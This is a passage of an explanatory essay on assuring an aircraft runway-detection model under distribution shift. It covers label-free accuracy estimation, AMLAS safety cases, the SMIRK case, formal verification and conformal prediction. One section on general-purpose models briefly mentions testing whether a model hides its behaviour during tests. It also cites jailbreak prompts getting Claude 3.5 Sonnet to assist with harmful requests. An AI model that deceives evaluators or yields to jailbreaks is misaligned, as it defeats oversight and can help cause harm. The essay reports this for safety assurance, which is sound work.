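Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, state this argument as an exact condition. The accuracy of an arbitrary model in new conditions is identifiable if and only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions together fix a single rule linking inputs to right answers, P(Y|X). If they do, the error follows from that rule. If two different rules remain possible, they must disagree about the probability of a runway in some images. Suppose a detector answers "no runway" wherever the first rule makes a runway more likely than the second does, and "runway" wherever it makes one less likely. Its error rate is higher under the first rule than under the second, and the data can't be used to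 determine which rule is true.

The result concerns arbitrary models, so a particular detector might still have the same error rate under both if the disagreements between the two rules happen to cancel out. The company would need new labels or a further assumption to know that they did.

Ordinary changes can cause the same difficulty as an unrepainted taxiway. Garg and colleagues prove that a covariate shift and a label-frequency shift can produce identical new inputs but different error rates. For example, the company might test a crude detector, which reports a runway whenever an image contains a bright strip, on 1,000 old images.

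| Right answer | Bright strip | No bright strip |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | 450 | 50 |
| No runway | 150 | 350 |

The detector is wrong on 150 of the 600 images with a bright strip (25%) and 50 of the 400 without one (12.5%), so its overall error rate is 20%. On a new route, the share of images with a bright strip falls from 60% to 36%. If this is a covariate shift, the error rate for each group stays the same, and the overall error rate becomes 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%.

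If the frequency of runways has changed instead, 90% of runway images and 30% of the others still contain a bright strip. Runways must then have fallen to 10% of all images, because the share of images with a strip is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. The errors are runways without a strip and other images with one, so the new error rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. The unlabelled images are equally consistent with an improvement in accuracy and a substantial loss.

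### Assumptions that allow an estimate

Both calculations are sound if engineers know which kind of shift has occurred. Under covariate shift, they can weight each old test result by how much more or less common its input has become, as long as the old inputs include every kind of new input. This method produced the foggy-coast figures of 6.6% and 2.3%, with visibility as the only input. Results at the foggiest level counted 20 times as much as before. The calculation assumed that fog of a given thickness is no harder to handle on the coast than elsewhere.

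When only the frequency of each answer has changed, the weights depend on those frequencies. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls estimating them the most challenging step, because the new data come without answers.

Only knowledge from outside the images can justify either choice, for example that the airline added one foggy airport and changed nothing else. Changes this simple are uncommon. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most work on estimating performance without labels has relied on strong assumptions about where the change originates. The paper covers cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty, which for the runway finder might mean a new airport and a dirty lens in the same month.

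Other methods estimate the new error rate from the model's own behaviour, without specifying the kind of shift. Garg and colleagues proposed one called Average Thresholded Confidence. If the old error rate is 1%, the method finds the confidence score below which 1% of the old test images fall. The share of new images below that score is its estimate of the new error rate. The method works as long as that share still matches the error rate in the new conditions.

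On several common benchmarks, Garg and colleagues found average estimation errors between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points. The method did worse when the new images showed subgroups that were missing from training, as would happen if a model learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. The average error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points on a benchmark of living things and from 10.3 to 18.3 points on one of non-living things.

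In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) compared three earlier methods of estimating accuracy and found that they usually overestimated it, by more as true accuracy fell. If the runway finder's accuracy dropped sharply, such an estimate would overstate it most when the crew most needed a warning.

Their own method aims for a cautious upper limit instead. It trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on old images and to disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the critic can't find much to disagree about, the true answers probably don't differ much from the model's answers either. The bound is

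new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on old images) + sampling allowance

Suppose the old error is 1% and the critic disagrees with the runway finder on 2% of old images and 9% of new ones. With 10,000 images on each side, the sampling allowance at 95% confidence is 2.7 points, so the new error is at most 10.7%. This bound is usable, and its allowance is much smaller than one of 57 points.

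The "almost" in the title refers to an assumption that the gap between old and new disagreement is at least as large for the critic as it would be for the true answers. Rosenfeld and Garg found that it held in practically all their tests, including some in which accuracy fell by as much as 70%. They also show that, apart from the sampling allowance, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The evidence for it therefore comes from past benchmarks. The unrepainted taxiway breaks the assumption because the true answers agree with the runway finder about the old images of the strip and disagree about identical new ones, which a critic cannot do.

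Training algorithms need a smooth quantity to optimise, so the critic is trained on a substitute for the raw count of disagreements. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that optimising the existing substitutes, including the one from 2023, can fail to maximise the true disagreement. When the critic finds too little disagreement, the bound is too low. Training with their replacement gave a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. This makes the bound safer to use, but their analysis still assumes covariate shift.

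*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that, on a real sensing task, most estimates from the steadier of two methods came within ten percentage points of the true error rate. Estimates this precise could reveal a collapse like A's jump to 60%, but they could not check the company's tighter limits. The method also uses the mix of correct labels in the training data as its reference, so its estimates may be wrong if that mix changes.

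*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that tracks a gradual shift step by step without labels, but requests some when its uncertainty estimate passes a threshold. One of the method's tests used yearbook portraits from several decades, in which people's appearance changes slowly.

Labels from the new conditions remove the ambiguity. One check of the airport's records would distinguish the runway from the taxiway, and labels for 299 approaches in a new kind of fog would let the company apply the 3/n rule to that fog. Labels for the runway finder are fairly easy to get, because after a landing the aircraft's recorded position and a survey map show where the runway was. But the company can get them only after aircraft have flown in those conditions, and the authority has to decide beforehand whether to allow those flights.

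## How a safety case argues about a learned component

The authority bases that decision on the company's safety case, which has to explain why test results from some conditions justify flights in others. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators moved from checking compliance with rules to setting goals and requiring operators to show how they met them. Offshore oil and the railways took up the approach after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The approach suits fast-moving technology, where detailed rules soon become outdated.

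### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for instance that the runway finder is acceptably safe for landing airliners within its ODD. The level below contains smaller claims that together would make it true, and the argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. Boxes at the side record the context (this model, this aircraft, this ODD) and the company's assumptions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only while its context holds.

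A safety case must support each claim with evidence or further claims, but its argument tree can look complete even when an assumption has no support. A company that can't find evidence for a claim can so reword it as an assumption, and claims about changed conditions are obvious candidates.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of the tree that concerns a learned component. Its six stages run alongside development, and a team that finds a problem at one stage goes back to an earlier one. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument and a list of documents that the team needs to fill it in. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional car that has to detect stop signs.

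The first stage, scoping, produces the safety requirements for the component. They come from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle and don't mention machine learning. The car's main requirement is to detect and correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of it. That distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road, so the weather affects the requirement before anyone collects an image. At this stage, the team also records the assumption that the hazard analysis found the right requirements.

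In the second stage, the team turns these into requirements it can measure on a model, and justifies the translation. Under AMLAS, the measurable requirements must cover both performance and robustness. The car's detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. To count as robust, it must keep that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign damage and how much of the sign is hidden.

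This robustness requirement is stricter and narrower than the five-part requirement for the runway finder. It names the shifts, gives a rough scale of severity (fog runs from "none" to "high"), and allows no extra loss of performance in bad weather. But it doesn't cover noticing a shift or responding to it, which AMLAS leaves to its last stage. It also covers only variation that experts expect in normal operation, so a detector could meet it and still fail in snow, which is not on the list.

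The third stage produces separate data sets for development, internal testing and final verification, along with evidence that they are fit for use. The data must be relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. For the car, completeness means samples of every viable combination of the six features, up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each would meet this requirement as worded, but passing a single test shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that combination is at most 95%. The collected images include too few of heavy rain, so the fictional team adds synthetic ones.

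The fourth stage produces the trained model, a log of the decisions behind it and the internal test results. Several candidate models may meet the requirements, so the team must also justify its choice, for example by explaining how many false alarms it accepts to miss fewer signs.

The fifth stage produces verification results from data that played no part in development. These data should over-represent difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. Over-representing them is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate on these data does not estimate the failure rate on the road unless the team reweights the results.

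The team can also add artificial fog in gradually increasing amounts and find the point at which the score falls below 0.90. In an illustrative graph, this happens at 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no fog. If fog never gets that thick in normal operation, the team can argue that the detector meets the robustness requirement. The team can calculate the graph, but to support this argument it also needs to know how 0.5 compares with real fog and how thick real fog will get. Habli and colleagues report results from this technique on several small image classifiers. As the haze increased, a different model became the most accurate, so a developer who chose a model by its accuracy on clean images would have picked the wrong one for thick haze.

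The sixth stage, deployment, produces a log of assumptions and a set of tests on the final hardware. The log covers the computer, the sensors, the software libraries, the mix of inputs the team expects in service, and how the system will detect that it has left its safe scope. Engineers can check the hardware entries before release. For instance, if the car needs a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, they can rerun the verification tests with it. They can't test future inputs in advance, so the template calls for monitoring throughout the system's life.

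### A small safety case for the runway finder

Following these stages, the company might rest its main claim on five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A correct box by 1,000 metres in 99% of approaches is good enough for safety | Hazard analysis, trials with crews | Crews will react in service as they did in the trials |
| 2. The test images represent operation | Weather records, camera specifications, a split by airport | The coming years will resemble the years on record |
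| 3. The box is right in at least 98.8% of images like the test images | 9,900 correct boxes out of 10,000 | The images are independent |
| 4. Misses stay within the permitted share at every visibility level | Recorded approaches in haze, rendered ones in thick fog | The model reacts to rendered fog as it would to real fog |
| 5. The system notices when conditions leave the ODD, and hands over in time | Tests in conditions that the engineers chose | Real departures will resemble the chosen ones |

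Claim 3, on accuracy, rests almost entirely on counting. An inspector can recount the boxes, check the images for near-copies and ask for more images. The claim is stated with 95% confidence.

Changed conditions first enter at claim 2. The company has some evidence that its test images represent operation. Ten years of weather reports from the destination airports would show how common fog has been, and the company could compare that with its test set. But such evidence is limited, as the stop-sign example shows. There, the images must represent those from the car's own camera, but they come from a different one. The justification is that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. This is a sensible judgement, but nobody in the example has measured how the change of camera affects the detector.

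They come up again in claim 4, the robustness claim, which has less evidence the thicker the fog gets. Real approaches in light haze are easy to collect, but the company has to render most of the thick fog. At the worst level, where detector A's performance dropped sharply, the claim therefore depends mainly on the simulator. A mathematical proof might replace some of these tests, but it too would need a correct description of fog.

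Claim 5 introduces the deployment assumptions. The company can test its monitor on snow, smoke and a dirty lens, but it has no results for changes its engineers did not choose to test, and it needs the monitor most for those changes.

A larger accuracy test would not make the case sound, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a formula gives a 5% chance that the accuracy test gave a misleading result through bad luck, and in the engineers' opinion there is a 10% chance that next year's approaches will differ from the test in some important way. The chance of at least one of these is then at most 15%. Testing on ten times as many images could cut the 5% to almost nothing, but the total would still be about 10%.

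### Kinds of uncertainty in the argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, offer a way to describe the difference between those two numbers. They treat a safety requirement as a contract. For every input i to the model M,

if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the system. G is the guarantee, such as a correct box around the runway. No realistic model honours the contract every time, so the company has to show that it does so often enough:

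P(G(i, M(i)) holds, given that A(i) holds) ≥ the acceptable level

This probability depends on how often each input occurs in operation, which nobody knows exactly. The company therefore estimates the failure rate from test samples and counts each sample equally. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimate and the actual failure rate.

Weighting all five visibility levels equally gave detector A an estimated miss rate of 14.5%, compared with 0.97% in ordinary traffic. That estimate is too high, which is the cautious direction, but it would be far too low at an airport where most approaches took place in the thickest fog.

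Burton and Herd sort the uncertainties into four levels, using a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is chance in the world itself. The runway finder might succeed in one fog and fail in a similar one. Level 2 is uncertainty that a confidence interval can express, such as the gap between a measured error rate of 1% and an upper bound of 1.18%. Level 3 is uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete, for example whether 10,000 images from a few dozen airports include everything that matters. At level 4, engineers may not understand the situation well enough to know what matters. A second scale grades how severe each uncertainty is, from certainty through "mild" and "severe" to ignorance. An argument deserves high confidence if its uncertainty is only mild at all four levels.

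The company's accuracy claim does well at levels 1 and 2. Its claim that the test images represent operating conditions raises questions at levels 3 and 4, where assessment relies increasingly on judgement rather than numbers. According to Burton and Herd, the assurance gap is particularly sensitive to uncertainty at these two levels.

Burton and Herd examine how the safety case for a pedestrian detector could justify relying on out-of-distribution detection, the automatic flagging of unfamiliar inputs, and find the argument hard to make. Engineers need a precise definition of familiar inputs before they can define unfamiliar ones. Because unfamiliar inputs are rare, the evidence has to come largely from artificial tests. Even when the model fails on an unfamiliar input, it is hard to show that the unfamiliarity caused the failure.

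Burton and Herd consider a convincing safety case inconceivable with current methods when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. If engineers understand the system well, a convincing case may eventually be possible even in an uncertain environment. It may also be possible for an opaque neural network with a simple, well-defined task. The runway finder probably fits this last description, as long as its ODD stays small. Each condition the company adds to the ODD makes the task less simple.

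Burton's more recent work has not closed the gap. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) set out what is still missing before AI-based systems can reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They expect their combined extensions to existing methods to only partly reduce the gaps. In the abstract of a talk for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Burton describes the move from deterministic safety engineering to assurance under open-world uncertainty as a paradigm shift.

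### SMIRK, a complete public case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component, published with the software under an open-source licence. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator. It detects them with YOLO, a neural network that locates and labels objects in a single pass over the image. The team followed AMLAS and believed theirs was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its authors.

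The safety case for SMIRK was large, with 34 documents as evidence, even though SMIRK's operating conditions were kept to a minimum. The runway company will probably need a larger one, because its runway finder has to cope with real weather at many airports, while SMIRK has one function in a small simulated world.

SMIRK relies on out-of-distribution detection for unfamiliar inputs, and this is meant to let it fail safely where the model can't be trusted. Strange scenes are rare, and a simulator partly solves that problem by letting engineers produce them on demand, but the engineers still have to decide which ones to produce.

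Borg and colleagues relied on tests rather than formal proofs, which they considered much less mature for networks of this kind. They tested the whole braking system in simulation as well as scoring the detector on a set of images, because many safety violations do not appear when the model is tested alone. If a detector missed a pedestrian in two frames out of fifty, its image score would hardly change, but the effect on braking would depend on which two frames it missed.

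The team's main warning about its data is that training on simulated images particularly limits the validity of negative examples, the images that teach a detector what is not a pedestrian. This is probably because a simulator contains only the objects that somebody modelled, whereas a real street has shop dummies, posters and statues. A runway finder trained on rendered landscapes could similarly mistake a straight stretch of motorway for a runway. The team also found the scores for object detectors so unintuitive that its members needed internal training. They had to agree on the formula for choosing between candidate models, because it determines how to trade one kind of error against another.

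Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for the machine learning in SMIRK. Even if they are right, the claim covers only a simulated road, and moving to real streets would be a distribution shift that needed its own evidence. The case may be most useful for experiments on safety cases. The team suggests studying extensions of the ODD. For example, a researcher could add rain to SMIRK's conditions and count how many of the 34 documents had to change.

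### Confirmation bias

The company writes a safety case to show that the runway finder is safe, so its engineers have a motive to look for favourable evidence and explain away the rest. Psychologists call this tendency confirmation bias. For example, if rendered fog gives good results at four visibility levels and a terrible one at the fifth, the engineers might include the four good results and dismiss the fifth as a rendering fault, even though all five came from the same simulator. Claims about changed conditions are especially vulnerable to this bias because there are few real data to contradict them.

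Safety cases have also drawn criticism on other grounds. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, and Habli and colleagues cite the 2009 review of the loss as a warning that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. They also cite critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who see no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate. Habli and colleagues advocate safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they seem reasonable, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work.

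One way to counter the bias is to require engineers to look for objections. Burton and Herd use a scheme in which engineers attach a separate "confidence argument" to important links in the safety case. For each link, the engineers must give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining doubts and explain why those doubts are too small to matter. For the claim that the test images represent operation, the doubts might include new airports, a replacement camera and a winter worse than any on record. The authority can then ask about any doubt missing from the list. Some researchers also calculate an overall confidence score, but Burton and Herd note that such a score depends on subjective inputs.

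Independent review is another safeguard, because a reviewer with nothing to gain from approval would be less inclined to dismiss an unfavorable result, such as one from tests in fog. AMLAS requires verification data to be collected independently of the model's development, and asks those choosing the data to adopt an "adversarial mindset". Publication extends review to outsiders, and anyone can inspect both SMIRK's safety argument and its software.

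These measures are worth having, but they counter bias better than ignorance, because reviewers can raise only the changes they think of. Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Deploying the system revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design, in which it gave a correct positive result but marked too little of the tissue.

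### Models with no list of conditions

A safety case for the runway finder depends throughout on the ODD, but a large language model usually has no equivalent. Its developer may release it without knowing whether people will use it to draft letters or to check drug doses. The usual definition of a safety case is then hard to apply, because it assumes a given use and setting. There is also no agreed baseline for measuring distribution shift.

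Work on safety cases for these models has therefore focused on capabilities instead of context. Developers ask whether a model could do things that would be unacceptable almost anywhere, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or hiding its behaviour during tests. Habli and colleagues include this approach in their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument.

The BIG argument links four smaller arguments. The ethical argument, at the top, covers who benefits from a system, who bears the risk and whether the balance is fair. The system argument covers the whole product in its setting, with separate claims for safety inside and outside its defined operating context. The other two arguments are about the models and support the system argument. One is based on AMLAS and covers models with a specific purpose, such as the runway finder. The other covers the capabilities of general-purpose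 models.

In the capability argument, the developer claims that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. The developer must define those outcomes and then consider each capability in turn. It can argue either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. These controls may include the model's trustworthy behaviour or oversight by another AI system that the developer has reason to trust. The evidence comes from capability tests, independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

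In effect, the developer replaces a list of conditions with a list of capabilities. If the model is truly unable to do something, the argument holds however people use the model. But testers may miss an ability that a later user finds, and Habli and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute on the difficulty of eliciting what evolving models can do.

An argument from good behaviour depends much more on the test conditions. Habli and colleagues give the example of a joint British and American evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier language model from Anthropic. The model could assist with potentially harmful requests when given "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. An opponent chooses this kind of distribution shift to exploit the model's weak points, unlike the fog that affects the runway finder.

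Once somebody puts a general-purpose model to a specific use, the safety case again needs a list of conditions. Habli and colleagues want the developer to assess the safety risk as soon as that setting is known. If the company rebuilt its runway finder on a general-purpose vision model, it would still need an ODD, a robustness requirement and a log of deployment assumptions. The capability argument would add support, but it would not show how the model performs in fog.

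## The view that the loss can be bounded by proof

Some researchers would give the authority a mathematical proof before those flights. Unlike a test, which covers only the images in it, a proof can cover every image in an infinite set, including images nobody has taken or rendered. If engineers can define a set of shifts mathematically, the runway finder's worst performance over that set is a definite number. They may then be able to calculate a limit on the loss in advance, which would let the company certify the degradation directly.

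This approach also addresses the problem of the two worlds with the same pictures. A proof starts from a set of new images, each made by altering an old image in a stated way, and assumes that each keeps the old image's right answer. The authority can see this assumption and accept or reject it. In the five-part requirement, the set supplies the shifts and the scale of severity, and the proof supplies the permitted loss.

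### A guaranteed accuracy curve

Kumar and colleagues built a proof of this kind for whole distributions. They measure change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between old images and the new ones they are paired with, under the pairing that makes this average smallest. The distance is at most 0.2 if a new camera tints every image by 0.2 units, or if a quarter of the images change by 0.8 and the rest stay the same. For colour, a change of one unit doubles the strength of the red, green or blue channel before the software rescales the image. Two images with different right answers are infinitely far apart, so the unrepainted taxiway lies outside every finite distance.

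The proof applies to a randomised version of the model. Before the model receives an image, the software adds a random tint of its own, drawn from a normal distribution with spread σ. An image and a slightly tinted copy then produce largely overlapping ranges of randomised images. The model's chance of being right can differ between the two only as far as those ranges fail to overlap. For a tint of size ε, the difference is at most

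ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Since ψ rises less and less steeply, the average loss over many images can't exceed ψ of their average change. So for every shift within distance ε,

new accuracy ≥ old accuracy − ψ(ε)

Suppose the randomised runway finder scores 95% on ordinary images with σ = 0.8. Its accuracy is at least 85% at a distance of 0.2, 75% at 0.4, 57% at 0.8 and 27% at 1.6. The company would have this curve before any aircraft flew with the new camera. A larger σ flattens the curve, but the heavier random tinting usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

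Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They still had to estimate the accuracy before the shift by sampling, and used 100,000 samples for 99.9% confidence. For changes of hue, they rotated the colours of each image by a random angle around the whole colour wheel. An image and a hue-shifted copy then give the same range of randomised images, so ψ is zero and the guaranteed accuracy stays at 87.9% however far the hue moves. For tints, they kept one colour channel at random and discarded the other two, which gave a constant guarantee of 87.1%. Both guarantees are constant because the randomising step destroys the information that the shift would change. Losing hue is probably acceptable for a runway finder but not for a model that reads traffic lights.

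Since ε is an average, the whole change may fall on a few images. An attacker could alter only the images that the model finds hardest, and fog at a single airport could have a similar effect. The guarantee would still hold for overall accuracy, but accuracy on the affected images could drop as sharply as detector A's.

The colour distance is also infinite whenever no tint turns one image into the other. If the airline moves a tenth of its flights from one airport to another, the new mix has fewer pictures of the first and more of the second, and tinting cannot correct that. The company could allow for the change in traffic with the total variation bound, but this would loosen the guarantee by ten percentage points.

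### Proofs around single images

Formal verification starts from one image and tries to prove that the model's answer stays the same throughout a set of altered versions. A toy network with two inputs shows how. Let a be the brightness of a runway stripe and b the brightness of the tarmac beside it, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network reports a runway when this result is positive:

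2 × max(0, a − b) − 0.5

In one image a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so the result is 0.7. If each pixel may vary by up to 0.1, the difference a − b lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the result lies between 0.3 and 1.1. The result is always positive, so one calculation covers infinitely many images. If each pixel may vary by up to 0.2, the result lies between −0.1 and 1.5, and the proof fails because the result can be negative.

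But suppose the real change is extra light, which raises both pixels by 0.2. Then a − b is still 0.6 and the network is still right. The proof failed because it allowed the stripe to darken while the tarmac brightened, which extra light cannot do. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to pixel-by-pixel limits on real networks. A limit wide enough to include a physical change also includes many images that the change could never produce, so the bounds are too loose to prove anything useful.

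The remedy is to describe the change itself. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) do this for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation in *Certified geometric robustness*. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify runway detection. For a rotation, its software calculates each pixel's value at a handful of angles, then fits one straight line below the values and another above them. The pixel's value could cross these lines between the chosen angles, so the software calculates a limit on how fast the value can change as the image turns, and moves the lines far enough apart to contain it at every angle. It then passes the lines through the network layer by layer, as the toy example did with intervals. The image passes if the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for any other.

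Cohen and colleagues tested a network that read 98 of 100 handwritten digits correctly, and certified all 98 against every rotation up to 30 degrees in either direction. This took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for an earlier method on slower hardware. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 of 100 images correctly, and they certified 65 of those for rotations up to 10 degrees. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection, they certified 18 of 100 for rotations up to 5 degrees. The method so far applies to classifiers, which name what is in an image, and the team plans to extend it next to detectors, which draw boxes around objects.

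A failed proof doesn't show that the model fails. When Cohen and colleagues divided the digits' range of rotation into 6-degree pieces instead of 1-degree pieces, they certified only 86 of the digits, although the network was the same. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), which verifies a model that locates landmarks on a parked aircraft, gives the same warning about its own method.

Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, applied their method to camera movements. One test case was a classifier that judges whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They could certify only 16% of test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to one degree. An aircraft at 70 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in about a seven-hundredth of a second. The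 developers had not trained this classifier to be robust, so doing that might improve the figures a good deal.

Even a perfect score would be a guarantee for each image, not for a condition. If the company certified all 10,000 of its test images against small rotations, none of those proofs would apply to an image from a new airport next winter, because that image is not a small rotation of any test image. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) states more generally that neural network verification covers local robustness, not correctness everywhere.

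The company can generalize from single images to a population only by sampling. If the 100 digits were a random sample, then with 98 of them certified, the company could be 95% confident that at least 93.8% of digits from the same source would pass too. This guarantee covers shifted data, since it holds for any rotation of each digit within the 30 degrees. But it assumes that new digits, before rotation, come from the same source as the sample.

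### Conformal prediction with changed weights

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer. For the runway finder, the set could be a margin around the runway's predicted position. The company takes n labelled images not used in training and sorts the prediction errors, measured in pixels, from smallest to largest. For 80% coverage, the margin is the error at position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up, in the sorted list. If the next image comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any place among the others, so it falls within the margin at least 80% of the time, however the model works.

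Suppose ten images give errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 pixels in clear air, and 6 and 12 pixels in haze. Since 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, the margin is the ninth-smallest error, 6 pixels.

Haze then rises from 20% of images to 50%. *Available Guardrails* cites a 2019 paper by Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues for handling known covariate shifts like this one. The weights work as they did for the foggy coast, with 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hazy image and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a clear one. The eight clear images together weigh 5, as do the two hazy ones. If the next image is hazy, it adds a weight of 2.5 with an unknown error, bringing the total to 12.5. The margin has to cover 80% of that, or 10. Errors up to 6 pixels account for only 7.5, so the margin rises to 12 pixels.

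This comes close to graceful degradation. The coverage stays at 80%, the margin doubles, and the wide margin is a warning that the position is uncertain. If the company asked for 90% coverage, the margin would have to cover a weight of 11.25, but the ten old images have a total weight of only 10, so the method would return an unlimited margin, which is useless but not misleading.

The guarantee still has gaps. Coverage of 80% is an average, which could be 95% in clear air and 65% in haze. If no old image shows snow, the company has no snow images to give a larger weight. The weights also have to be right. If the company expects haze in 35% of images when the true share is 50%, the expected and true weather mixes are 0.15 apart in total variation, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 80% to 65%. In the ten-image example, the margin happens to stay at 12 pixels, so the company couldn't detect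 the weaker guarantee from the output.

### The price of a certificate

*Available Guardrails* measured how much harm wrong weights do in practice, for models that decline to answer when their confidence score is too low. The usual certificate is a claim that at least 90% of accepted answers are right in every group that matters to the user, such as each type of request. The chance that any of these certificates is wrong is at most 10%.

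The test behind it extends the 3/n rule to samples with some errors. For each group, it counts the errors among n accepted answers and calculates the probability of seeing so few if the true error rate were 10%. The group is certified if that probability is at most the 10% allowance divided by the number of groups.

A sound model can fail to get a certificate because there are too few data. With a 10% limit on the error rate and a stricter 5% allowance for wrongly certifying a model, one group with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 accepted answers for an 80% chance of passing. Fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the limit, the fifty groups need 13,407 each. For a runway finder with fifty combinations of weather and light, that would be about 670,000 approaches.

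Certification can also force a model to decline most cases, even without distribution shift. One test system, a language model that chooses which software function to call, could answer every case under a 70% precision target, 79% of cases under an 80% target, and only 17% under a 90% target. A filter for toxic comments could answer 97% of its cases under the 90% target.

The shift experiments used requests to a virtual assistant, with five trained models and thirty repetitions for each. To create a label-frequency shift, the experimenters raised the share of requests outside the assistant's list of topics from about 6% in the ordinary data to 30%. To create a conditional shift, they turned some of the models' confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

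| Shift | Repair | Precision | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests off the list | None | 0.753 | Not given |
| 30% of requests off the list | Exact weights | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests off the list | Estimated weights | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Conditional, 5% severity | New labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Conditional, 10% severity | New labels | No answers | 0 |

Exact weights restored the promised 90% precision, but calculating them requires knowing how the mix of requests has changed. A company running the assistant would have to estimate the weights, for example by training a second model to tell old data from new. With estimated weights, the assistant answered more requests, but its precision fell below the target. The certificate would have been false because of errors in the weights, not a flaw in the theorem.

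Under the conditional shift, no weights could help, because the requests looked the same as before.

The monitor that caught only 11.3% of a small conditional shift in 2,000 probes was labelling 5% of the traffic and checking two signals at 40 points. It had to divide its allowance for false alarms among all these checks, which made each one less sensitive. By the time such a monitor raises an alarm, users have already received many of the wrong answers. *Available Guardrails* acknowledges this and limits all its formal guarantees to the distribution that supplied the certification data.

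### Fog, glare and a new camera

How well do these mathematical sets match the changes that worry a pilot? Fog is the best case for the view, because physics offers a formula. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how researchers add uniform fog to clear street photographs with the Koschmieder model. For a pixel that shows something at distance d,

foggy value = clear value × e^(−βd) + fog brightness × (1 − e^(−βd))

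The number β is the density of the fog, roughly 3 divided by the visibility. A visibility of 5,000 metres corresponds to a β of 0.6 per kilometre, and 1,500 metres to 2.0.

The formula shows why a proof based on pixel-by-pixel limits can't cover fog. In perfectly clear air, a runway 1,000 metres away might have white stripes at a brightness of 0.9, tarmac at 0.3 and grass at 0.4. Fog with a density of 2.0 and a brightness of 0.8 raises the tarmac to 0.73, a change of 0.43. A set that lets every pixel change by up to 0.43 includes the foggy image, but it also includes one in which the stripes, tarmac and grass are all the same grey, at 0.6. No detector can find a runway in that image, so no proof over the set can succeed.

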